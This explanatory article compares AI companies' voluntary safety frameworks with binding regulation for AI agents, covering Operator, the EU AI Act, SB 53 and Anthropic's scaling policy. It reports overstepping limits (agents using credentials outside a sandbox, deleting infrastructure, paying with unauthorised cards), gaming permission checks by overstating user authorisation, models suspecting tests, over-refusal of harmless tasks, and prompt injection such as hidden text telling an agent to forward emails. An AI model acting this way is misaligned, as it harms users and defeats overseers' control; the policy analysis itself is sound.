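# Voluntary AI company safety frameworks and binding regulation for AI agents and computer-use systems

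## AI agents, company safety frameworks and binding rules

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, with limited human supervision. A computer-use agent operates a computer or browser as a person does, by reading the screen, clicking and typing. OpenAI released one called Operator to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US in January 2025, and other companies now sell similar products.

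Several AI companies have published safety frameworks, documents that set out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Companies wrote the first of these voluntarily. A binding rule is a legal duty, and a public authority or court can penalise those who breach it. Binding rules for AI agents arrived after the products did and still cover them unevenly.

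### What separates an agent from a chatbot

A chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent uses the same sort of language model, but the software around the model turns its output into actions, such as running a program, sending an email or filling in a form. That software also keeps a record of earlier steps and feeds it back to the model, so that later steps can depend on them.

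The line between a chatbot and an agent is a matter of convention. To select 30 widely used agents, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) required each system to meet four criteria. The system must make consequential decisions without continuous input from its user. It must break a high-level goal into parts, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. It must be able to change things on a computer as well as read them. It must also handle vague instructions across different tasks. Three tool calls is a low threshold, and many products that their makers still call chatbots now meet it.

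*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes autonomy, meaning how far a system acts without its user's involvement, from capability, meaning how well it performs on tests. It also observes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability tests. A company can make a very capable model ask before every purchase, or let a mediocre one run overnight with a credit card. Autonomy is therefore partly a product design decision, and testing the model alone will not reveal it.

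A chatbot usually does harm when a person acts on what it wrote, but Staufer and colleagues point out that an agent can do harm directly, for instance by breaking into a website. Some of that damage is permanent, because actions such as sending an email cannot be undone.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version, installed at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. The sums were trivial, but the loss came from a long run of small decisions, with no single faulty output for anyone to catch. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that regulators are unprepared for this because their rules assume a human user stands between an AI system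 and its effects.

### Booking a trip, and four ways to fail

Suppose a user asks a computer-use agent to book a return flight to Lisbon for under 300 euros. In the set-up described in Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the model chooses actions and the developer's application performs them on the computer. The application sends the model the user's request and a list of 17 permitted actions, such as taking a screenshot, clicking, typing and scrolling. The model first selects the screenshot action, and the application takes a screenshot and sends back the image. The model locates the destination box in the image and responds with a left click at that pixel position. After the application performs the click, the model responds with an action to type "Lisbon", and another screenshot shows whether the word is in the right box. The cycle repeats until the model responds without a further action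 or reaches the developer's step limit. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) divides the same loop into perception, reasoning and action.

The application that carries out the model's actions is the natural place for a safeguard, such as holding a payment until the user approves it. Anthropic's model can return several actions in one reply, and together they can complete a multistep task. Anthropic therefore tells developers who want human confirmation to check before each action. A developer who checks only once per reply may ask for approval after the agent has already bought a ticket.

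The simplest way an agent can fail is by making a mistake, such as booking a non-refundable fare for 7 March when the user wrote 3/7 to mean 3 July. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report on its Operator agent, describes a test of the model without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling everyday use. The model made 13 errors. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder set for the wrong date. OpenAI then trained the model to ask for confirmation before actions with outside effects, which by its own estimate cut the risk by about 90%. The model asked in 92% of the cases that called for it. These rates are more dated than the kinds of mistake, since they come from a model that completed 38.1% of the tasks on OSWorld, a test of general computer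 use on which people complete 72.4%.

A web page can also mislead the agent. The airline's site might contain a line, perhaps in type too faint for a person to notice, telling any AI system to forward the user's emails to a stranger. This is called prompt injection, where the model treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. OpenAI tested Operator on 31 such scenarios, all of which had fooled earlier versions. The model was susceptible in 62% of them without safeguards and in 23% after training.

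Defences have since improved a great deal. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, published in July 2026, reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 scenarios when two extra layers of software were in place, one that scans incoming content and one that blocks dangerous actions. Without those layers the success rate was 3.7%, so developers who build on the model alone do not get the same protection. Repeated attempts also help attackers. In a separate test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time.

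An agent's own user may also misuse it, for example by asking it to charge a flight to a stolen card. Companies train their models to refuse such requests, and Operator refused 97% of the harmful tasks in OpenAI's internal test, though it also refused many harmless ones. But refusals learned in conversation don't fully carry over to computer use. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* describes pilot tests from early 2026 in which the model also kept accounts for a criminal gang. Anthropic rarely or never saw such behavior in text-only exchanges. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites several studies that also found models often comply with harmful requests more readily as agents than as chatbots, so a model's good safety record in chat is weak evidence that it will be safe as an agent.

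In the last kind of failure, the agent pursues its goal by means nobody authorised. For example, if the user's card is declined while the agent is booking a flight, the agent might pay with an employer's card it finds saved in the browser. Nobody has attacked the agent or asked it for anything improper, and it hasn't misclicked, since the payment does get the flight booked.

Anthropic measures something close to this. It puts models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a computing environment meant to be sealed off) and gives them tasks, most of which cannot be solved without getting out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, across more than 1,800 scenarios, Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39%, and its November 2026 successor, Mythos 5.2, in 3.1%. The scenarios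 are designed to tempt the models, so neither figure is a rate for ordinary bookings. There is also reason to discount the improvement somewhat, because Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, a more restricted version of the same underlying model, were more likely than any other recent Claude model to say they suspected a test. Anthropic admits that this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

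OpenAI's 2025 report sorted the dangers by whether the user, the model or the website was at fault, which groups the model's errors with its use of unauthorised means. The two are better kept apart, because a confirmation step that catches an error may not catch an agent that works around the step. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a review of Anthropic's test results for the version in between, lists cases in which the model got past broken permission checks by overstating what its user had authorised. The distinction also matters in court. Misuse and prompt injection each involve a human wrongdoer, and an error looks like a product defect, but when an agent takes an unauthorised route to a legitimate goal, there may be no person who intended the act.

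### Safety frameworks and the conditional commitment

Most safety frameworks rest on a conditional commitment. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company delays release or further development until they are. The level of ability that triggers the stronger safeguards is called the capability threshold. In the paper's main example, the threshold is the ability to coach a malicious person through making a chemical or biological weapon. A company whose model can do that must first ensure that a determined user would reliably fail to get such help, and must guard the model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work) against theft.

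Conditional commitments are attractive partly for a political reason: people who expect the dangerous capability next year and people who expect it never can agree to the same commitment, because it requires little until the condition is met. Knowing when it has been met is difficult. Testers cannot give novices a model and see whether they build a weapon, so they use easier stand-in tasks and leave a margin by acting when results suggest that the threshold is near. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies that have added safeguards commonly analyse the remaining risk or write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

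The first company framework appeared in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, compares the twelve. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set them for halting development. The dangers they most often cover are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

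OpenAI's rules at the time it assessed Operator, its computer-use agent, allowed it to release only models rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards, according to the *Operator System Card*. OpenAI judged that computer use might plausibly affect results on two of its tests. One measured help with biological design work, where Operator succeeded 1% of the time. The other measured whether the model could acquire the money and computing power to keep copies of itself running. Operator rented a powerful cloud server in 60% of attempts, but it never earned money or set up a language model on a machine, and OpenAI held that a real danger required all three. OpenAI rated Operator "low" risk in both areas and released it.

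Neither the 13 errors in 100 tasks nor the 23% susceptibility to prompt injection affected those ratings. OpenAI addressed both through product design, outside the threshold system. This separation is reasonable for a document about catastrophes, but it means an agent can wipe a customer's files without coming near a threshold. Coverage of unauthorised action is only a little better. In METR's comparison, five companies (Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, Naver and xAI) go beyond AI research alone and list misalignment, loss of control or some form of advanced autonomy among the dangers they cover.

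The company itself normally decides whether a threshold has been crossed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic gathers a lot of data but then decides by "vibes", without stating what result would have triggered the next level. He added that most of the resulting decisions are good. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that outsiders often cannot compare or audit companies' thresholds, so a company can defend almost any pace of release while claiming commitments similar to its rivals'.

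### Four degrees of obligation

The same conditional sentence can bind a company loosely or tightly, depending on what stands behind it.

The least binding commitment is one the company may rewrite. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for their own revision. They have to, because tests go out of date, but the same clause lets a company that is approaching a threshold change it. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* includes a stricter-sounding pledge, which companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. The pledge was voluntary, and the companies set the thresholds themselves.

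Consumer law can give a company's public promises some legal force. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company for deception, which National Law Review's *Caught in the Middle* summarises as a material statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to that consumer's detriment. Within days of the first White House AI commitments in July 2023, a law firm's note, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), argued that the FTC could enforce them. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* raises the same possibility for the pledge on internal controls and outside audits that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. The headline of Duball's report on that pledge, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, makes the weaker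 claim that the commitments are morally binding.

The FTC has warned AI companies to honour their commitments to customers, wherever they made them. But the precedents it cited, according to MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*, involved GoodRx and BetterHelp allegedly sharing personal data for advertising. A company breaking its safety framework is a harder case, because the business whose server an agent breaks into may never have been a customer or read the promise.

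A law can bind a company more tightly by requiring it to publish and follow its own safety framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" one. Because the law requires compliance with the framework itself, a developer can violate it without misleading a consumer. The developer still chooses the thresholds, which gives it an incentive to write a modest framework that is easier to follow.

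Under the strictest arrangement, the law sets the standard and the company cannot change it. The EU AI Act is the main example, but it covers agents only partly. Most of its duties on AI systems apply only to uses it classes as high-risk, and many agents fall outside that class, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. The EU has also postponed those duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. A fixed standard also has to describe in advance what it regulates. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, almost four years before Operator's release, and Gardhouse and colleagues find that it is based on the assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable once the system is in use.

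## The release of computer-use agents and the timetable of the law

Anthropic released computer use as a public beta on 22 October 2024. The EU AI Act had entered into force less than three months earlier, and none of its obligations for companies applied yet. Over the next two years, computer-use agents went from an experimental developer feature to a common consumer product, but many of the binding rules that might cover them had still not taken effect.

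### Three launches

Anthropic called computer use experimental and error-prone in *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), and said it was releasing the feature early to get feedback from developers. Working from screenshots, Claude completed 14.9% of the tasks on OSWorld, compared with 7.8% for the next-best system. According to its companion post, *Developing a computer use model*, Claude accidentally stopped a screen recording during one demonstration and lost the footage. In another, it left a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

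In the same post, Anthropic explained why it released such a rough product. It argued that computer use mostly lets a model apply skills it already has, so the concern was present-day harms. The company assessed the model under its own safety framework and found that it needed no stronger safeguards than before. Later models probably would need them, and Anthropic thought it better to face the problems of computer use before then.

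This argument has a lot of merit, since an agent that fails 85% of its tasks can do fairly little harm while developers learn from it. But that period was short, as OpenAI's Operator more than doubled Claude's score three months later. Some of the people exposed to the agents' mistakes, such as website owners and email recipients, had also never signed up for a beta.

Anthropic left many of the precautions to developers. Its model card, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, advised them to run Claude on a dedicated virtual machine, limit its access to sensitive data, restrict which sites it could reach and keep a human involved in sensitive tasks. Anthropic built classifiers to detect harmful use. With a US election two weeks away, it also steered Claude away from posting on social media and using government websites. The US and UK AI safety institutes tested the model before Anthropic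 released it, but no law gave either institute a veto.

OpenAI was more cautious with Operator in January 2025. It started with a small group of users it could monitor closely, and it barred the agent from buying or selling stocks. On sensitive sites such as email, Operator paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page. A separate program monitored the screen for prompt injections and caught 99% of 77 attempts. An update made in a single day had raised that figure from 79%, but the attempts came from OpenAI's own collection of known attacks. OpenAI also recruited outside testers in twenty countries to try to get around the safeguards. It advised them to avoid tasks that could do real harm, and acknowledged that their findings might therefore miss the worst cases.

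In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) replaced the model in Operator with a version of its newer o3 model and kept the same layers of safeguards. Two months later it launched ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browser with a research tool, a terminal for running code and connections to users' accounts, such as Google Drive.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) warns that a successful prompt injection could do more damage than in earlier products, because the agent had more tools at once. In tests, the agent ignored irrelevant instructions on web pages in 95% of cases, up from 89% for the o3 version of Operator. But it resisted attempts to make it fetch sensitive data and send it out in 67% of cases, down from 75%. It also refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, down from 98%.

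These numbers describe the model alone, and OpenAI added restrictions outside the model to compensate. It switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent, cut the terminal off from most of the internet, and had the agent ask before completing purchases, which it did every time in testing. OpenAI said it might revisit the first two restrictions. The company again made the release decision itself. Its internal Safety Advisory Group recommended treating the agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry, then found OpenAI's safeguards against that risk sufficient. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio contributed tests but had no vote.

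By the end of 2025 Google had a computer-use model, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, and OpenAI, Perplexity and Opera had browsers with built-in agents. The models kept improving, but not in every respect. According to the security vendor NeuralTrust's summary of OpenAI's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6, the flagship version took actions its users had not authorised more often than GPT-5.5 did, including deleting infrastructure and moving credentials. OpenAI attributed the change to the model's greater persistence.

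### What the makers of 30 agents disclosed

Few agents come with launch documents as detailed as OpenAI's. For the 2025 AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues used language-model searches to find 95 candidate agents and kept 30 that were available at the end of 2025. Each had to pass the tests of agency described earlier and be a public, general-purpose product that people could use without engineering skills. It also had to either attract substantial public interest or come from a significant developer, such as one worth at least $1 billion. The sample contains 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms that businesses use to build their own agents.

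Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, using only public material, and a second person reviewed every entry. The researchers did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to send corrections, but the developers of only four agents replied substantively.

The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four agents, from three developers, had a system card (a published safety report) about the agent itself: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Even four may be too high, because a case study elsewhere in the paper counts only ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

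A report on the underlying model is a poor substitute for one on the agent, because it leaves out the tools, memory and permissions that the developer adds. Perplexity's browser agent Comet has the highest level of autonomy in the index and gives its user little chance to intervene once a task has begun. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or outside testing of it, although Perplexity has published research on resisting prompt injection.

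The index measures what companies publish, and some surely test more than they disclose, but outsiders have to work from what is public. Business platforms had the most gaps, with 66% of their safety fields empty compared with 44% for chat products, perhaps because they define safety mainly as data security and compliance. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) had already found that developers described their agents' capabilities in detail but said little about their safety practices. The second index uses stricter entry criteria, so comparing the two can't show whether disclosure has improved.

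### The lag in months

The lag is the time between when a kind of system goes on sale and when a binding rule on it becomes enforceable. Months in the table are completed months since Anthropic's beta. The AI Office is the European Commission body that enforces the AI Act against makers of general-purpose models.

| Event | Date | Months from the beta |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first safety framework | September 2023 | 13 before |
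| OpenAI's first safety framework | December 2023 | 10 before |
| EU AI Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 2 before |
| Anthropic's computer-use beta | 22 October 2024 | 0 |
| California's SB 53 takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 14 after |
| AI Office gains its enforcement powers | 2 August 2026 | 21 after |
| AI Act duties on stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | 37 after |
| AI Act duties on high-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 | 45 after |

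Anthropic and OpenAI each had a safety framework about 13 months before releasing their first computer-use product. One example of the dangers addressed by the containment measures in an early version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use". A company can write such a document quickly because it needs nobody else's agreement.

Each lag is three months shorter if it is counted from Operator, the first of the three launches aimed at consumers. The choice of what qualifies as a rule on agents makes a much bigger difference. SB 53 and the AI Office's powers over model makers concern the companies behind the most capable models, whatever products use those models. The high-risk duties cover AI in regulated products and in listed areas such as education and the administration of justice. An agent that books flights is in neither group,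 so its lag for the high-risk duties has no end date. The Act's lighter transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, can still cover it, and those began to apply on 2 August 2026.

Some agents that do fall under the high-risk duties may also escape them for a while. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union law that postponed the duties, confirms that the AI Act's grace period lets a company keep selling a type of system that was on the market before the cut-off date, but only until it significantly changes the design. OpenAI changed the model inside Operator after four months. If a swap like that counts as a significant change, the exemption could be worth much less to companies that sell agents.

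### Why the rules came later

The slow pace of legislation explains why the EU has no law specifically on agents. The AI Act took 39 months to go from proposal to entry into force, and at that pace a law proposed on the day Anthropic released its beta would enter into force in early 2028. But slow legislation can't explain the dates in the table, because the AI Act was already in force when the beta came out.

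The EU can also legislate quickly when missing a deadline has consequences. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties. The postponement became law eight months later, on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties would have begun to apply. Parliament and the Council had set themselves the deadline of finishing before the duties applied, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

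Another explanation is that legislators drafted the law before agents existed, which accounts for the poor fit better than for the delay. Gardhouse and colleagues find that most agents meet the Act's definition of an AI system, which covers machines with "varying levels of autonomy" whose outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments". Legislators could also update the text when they wanted to, as when they added the rules on general-purpose models late in the original negotiations. In 2026 they used the postponement law to ban AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, citing technological and social developments since the Act's adoption. None of that law's 47 introductory recitals mentions AI agents, though computer-use agents had been on sale for 21 months by then.

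Scarce evidence was a good reason to wait in October 2024, when Anthropic was releasing its computer-use feature partly to find out what would go wrong. It became a weaker reason in January 2025, when OpenAI published Operator's error rates and its susceptibility to prompt injection. Evidence about most of the market stayed scarce because companies did not publish it, and a duty to disclose would have been the natural remedy. Staufer and colleagues similarly conclude that voluntary reporting seems insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed.

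The effect of lobbying is harder to determine. In July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, publicly asked the Commission for a two-year pause. The EU granted less than they asked for, and it attributed the postponement to late technical standards, which set out in detail how companies can comply, as well as delays in setting up national authorities and the resulting extra costs. Companies had an interest in delay and the standards were in fact late, so the outcome alone cannot show whether lobbying or the late standards mattered more.

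The European Commission had proposed linking the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support tools, which could have left companies unsure when their obligations would begin. The final law sets fixed dates instead, as the Council of the EU's *Timeline* shows. The AI Office's powers over model makers stayed largely on schedule, according to the trade site ComplexDiscovery.

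The EU chose part of the lag between the beta and the high-risk duties by postponing the duties when agents were already on sale. The duties were originally due to apply to stand-alone systems on 2 August 2026, 21 months after the beta. The postponement added 16 months, or 43% of the total of 37. For AI built into regulated products, the original date was August 2027, and the postponement added 12 months, about a quarter of the total of 45.

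The rest of the lag was also a choice, but legislators made it without agents in mind. When they passed the Act in 2024, they gave companies two or three years to prepare. They also delayed the AI Office's power to enforce model makers' duties until a year after those duties began in August 2025. California's governor vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, a few weeks before Anthropic's beta. Signing it might have put binding duties on some makers of agents sooner, although the bill was not about agents.

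The postponement changed very little for most agents, however. It gave a company selling an agent to grade students 16 more months to comply, but the high-risk duties were never going to apply to an agent that books flights. Leaving general-purpose agents out of the high-risk category was the larger choice, and it has no end date.

### Guidance written for agents

Governments began issuing guidance specifically on agents in early 2026, but companies are not required to follow it. Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026, fifteen months after Anthropic's computer-use beta. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's digital ministry, MDDI, describes the framework as the world's first comprehensive guide for businesses on deploying agents responsibly. The framework recommends technical and organisational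 measures.

The law firm note Bird & Bird's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* says that compliance with the framework is voluntary, but that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A business that ignored the framework and then caused damage might therefore find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

The US government followed in February 2026 with an AI agent standards initiative at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST develops standards but cannot regulate, so a company that ignores its work on agents faces no penalty unless a law or contract makes the standards binding. The work could still matter for later regulation, because a legislature that wanted binding rules for agents would need similar technical standards to refer to. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems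 partly because the technical standards were not ready.

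## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first of the company safety frameworks, on 19 September 2023. It has revised the policy eight times, including five in 2026. The latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. In the early versions, Anthropic promised to stop developing a model if its safeguards fell behind. It now promises mainly to publish its assessment of the risks and its reasons for going ahead.

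### Safety levels and the early tests of autonomy

Anthropic built the first version of the policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which set out the safeguards required at each level of capability. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. ASL-2 was the baseline, and ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and theft of the model's weights.

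One trigger for ASL-3 was "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly the ability to acquire resources and keep running without human help. Anthropic tested for it with tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. It promised to test its models every three months and to leave a margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale.

Anthropic reviewed its own compliance after a year and lists several lapses in its log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). It finished one round of tests three days late and replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without first amending the policy. Some tests did not use basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. These are small failures, and few companies publish anything like this list. But Anthropic often responded by relaxing the requirement.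 It extended the testing interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin.

Those changes came in version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024, a week before Anthropic released its computer-use beta. It also turned the autonomy trigger into a "checkpoint". If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it further and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but would not have to apply them. Anthropic explained that the level of autonomy it had first chosen did not justify ASL-3. That was probably right for an agent that failed most of its tasks, but since then no level of general autonomy has been enough on its own to require stronger safeguards.

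Version 2.0 also introduced a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which Anthropic split in two in March 2025. The lower threshold was the ability to automate the work of an entry-level researcher. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this was because the model had reached the ceiling of most of the autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied primarily on a survey of 16 of its staff.

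### The rewrite of February 2026

Two weeks after that determination, Anthropic released version 3.0, a complete rewrite. It separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that automate AI research, for example, Anthropic recommends that all developers make a strong argument that even malicious insiders, up to the chief executive, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan for that threshold is a list of projects, such as keeping central logs of AI development and having AI search them for suspicious behaviour. Anthropic says of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

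Anthropic also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated public goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". Its record on these goals is mixed so far. In October 2026, months ahead of the deadline, it reported that an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards had matched or beaten the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. It postponed the deadline for one security project from May to September, then declared the project broadly achieved, although it had not focused on the physical security controls.

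According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company retired an alignment goal on 19 October 2026 that had been due on 1 October. Anthropic had planned to check a sample of its training data against Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. It tried this, found nothing that existing reviews had missed and stopped doing it routinely. It also conceded that it had challenged its own safety arguments less extensively than intended. Anthropic keeps the old goals online so that outsiders can follow such changes, which is a real advantage of the roadmap, but outsiders can do little when the company retires a goal after missing part of it.

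The most substantial addition is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each report must state how much risk Anthropic's models pose in absolute terms and explain why their benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models create the danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the decision.

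Risk Reports also cover some internal deployment, meaning use of a model by the company's own staff. Anthropic must include any internal model whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. Any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically counts as one of these. If Anthropic finds that an internal model poses much greater risks than those it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Under the now-retired alignment goal, the Responsible Scaling Officer could, "and usually will", allow temporary internal use before the alignment audit was complete.

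The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and is redacted so heavily that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The reviewer then receives a nearly complete version and has 30 days to comment publicly. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also require a review of any Risk Report, which may be private. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The company invited METR to review the automated-research sections of both its February and August reports before it had declared the threshold crossed.

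### The collective-action argument

Anthropic defends the rewrite by arguing that catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do. If one company paused to build safeguards while its rivals carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast the field moved. The company that paused would also no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, making the same argument to *Time*.

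Every leading company can reason this way. If each continues because it expects the others to, nobody pauses, and the argument itself contributes to the race. Anthropic has responded with commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no rival will soon catch up, it will delay development as needed to show that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all the rivals at that level have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own safeguards match theirs.

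Conditional promises are a sensible response to a collective-action problem because no company has to take on the burden alone, but these particular conditions will rarely hold. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That makes a clear and lasting lead unlikely. Strong evidence about every rival's safeguards is also hard to get because companies publish so little about them.

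Critics have focused on the promise Anthropic dropped. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old policy as a binary trigger, under which Anthropic would stop training at a threshold unless it could be certain of safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that people made decisions based on Anthropic's promises, and that breaking them will make future coordination between companies and governments harder. He credits the company for announcing the change before it had to act on it.

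Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the rewrite, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Some critics had noticed this well before 2026. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the policy never strictly required a pause and that Anthropic had presented it misleadingly.

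Both sides have a point, but the critics have the stronger case. The opening of version 2.2 described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. GovAI, which had no stake in the dispute, also reads the original as a commitment to pause. A clause that lets a company change its promise weakens the promise, and readers should have taken that into account, but the company still made one.

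GovAI also credits frameworks like Anthropic's with providing a foundation for regulation, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. If so, the original policy did some lasting good even though Anthropic later withdrew its central commitment. Anthropic uses a separate framework, not the RSP, to comply with SB 53.

### Misaligned systems and "dramatic acceleration"

Version 3.4 has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and two concern what AI systems might do when acting with some independence.

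The first of these thresholds covers high-stakes settings where a system is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals the developer did not intend. A system reaches the threshold when people rely on it heavily and it has extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate ability to pursue goals autonomously and deceive people. It must also be plausible that the system could irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe through sabotage. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

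Anthropic plans to report on its models' abilities and tendencies, and on how it monitors them. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out eight claims, much like a safety case. These include claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that monitoring and other controls would probably stop most of the remaining dangers. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

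The other threshold, automated research and development, has a numerical test. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It will also consider it met if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which means that:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate that it would expect without significant help from AI.
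- The new rate is also double the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such help, sustained over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the increase, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- Continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years would give 9 × 9 = 81, so the test requires a roughly 81-fold gain in a single year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

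In July 2026 Anthropic added that a steady overall rate of progress would not meet the test, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. For example, if a chip shortage halved the rate and AI tools doubled it again, the overall rate would be unchanged and Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. This makes sense if the aim is to detect a runaway process in which AI keeps speeding up its own development. The test is less useful for measuring how much of the research humans still understand, since AI could be doing a large share of the work even at a steady rate.

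Anthropic came close to this threshold within weeks. Its August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR saw the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks were low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

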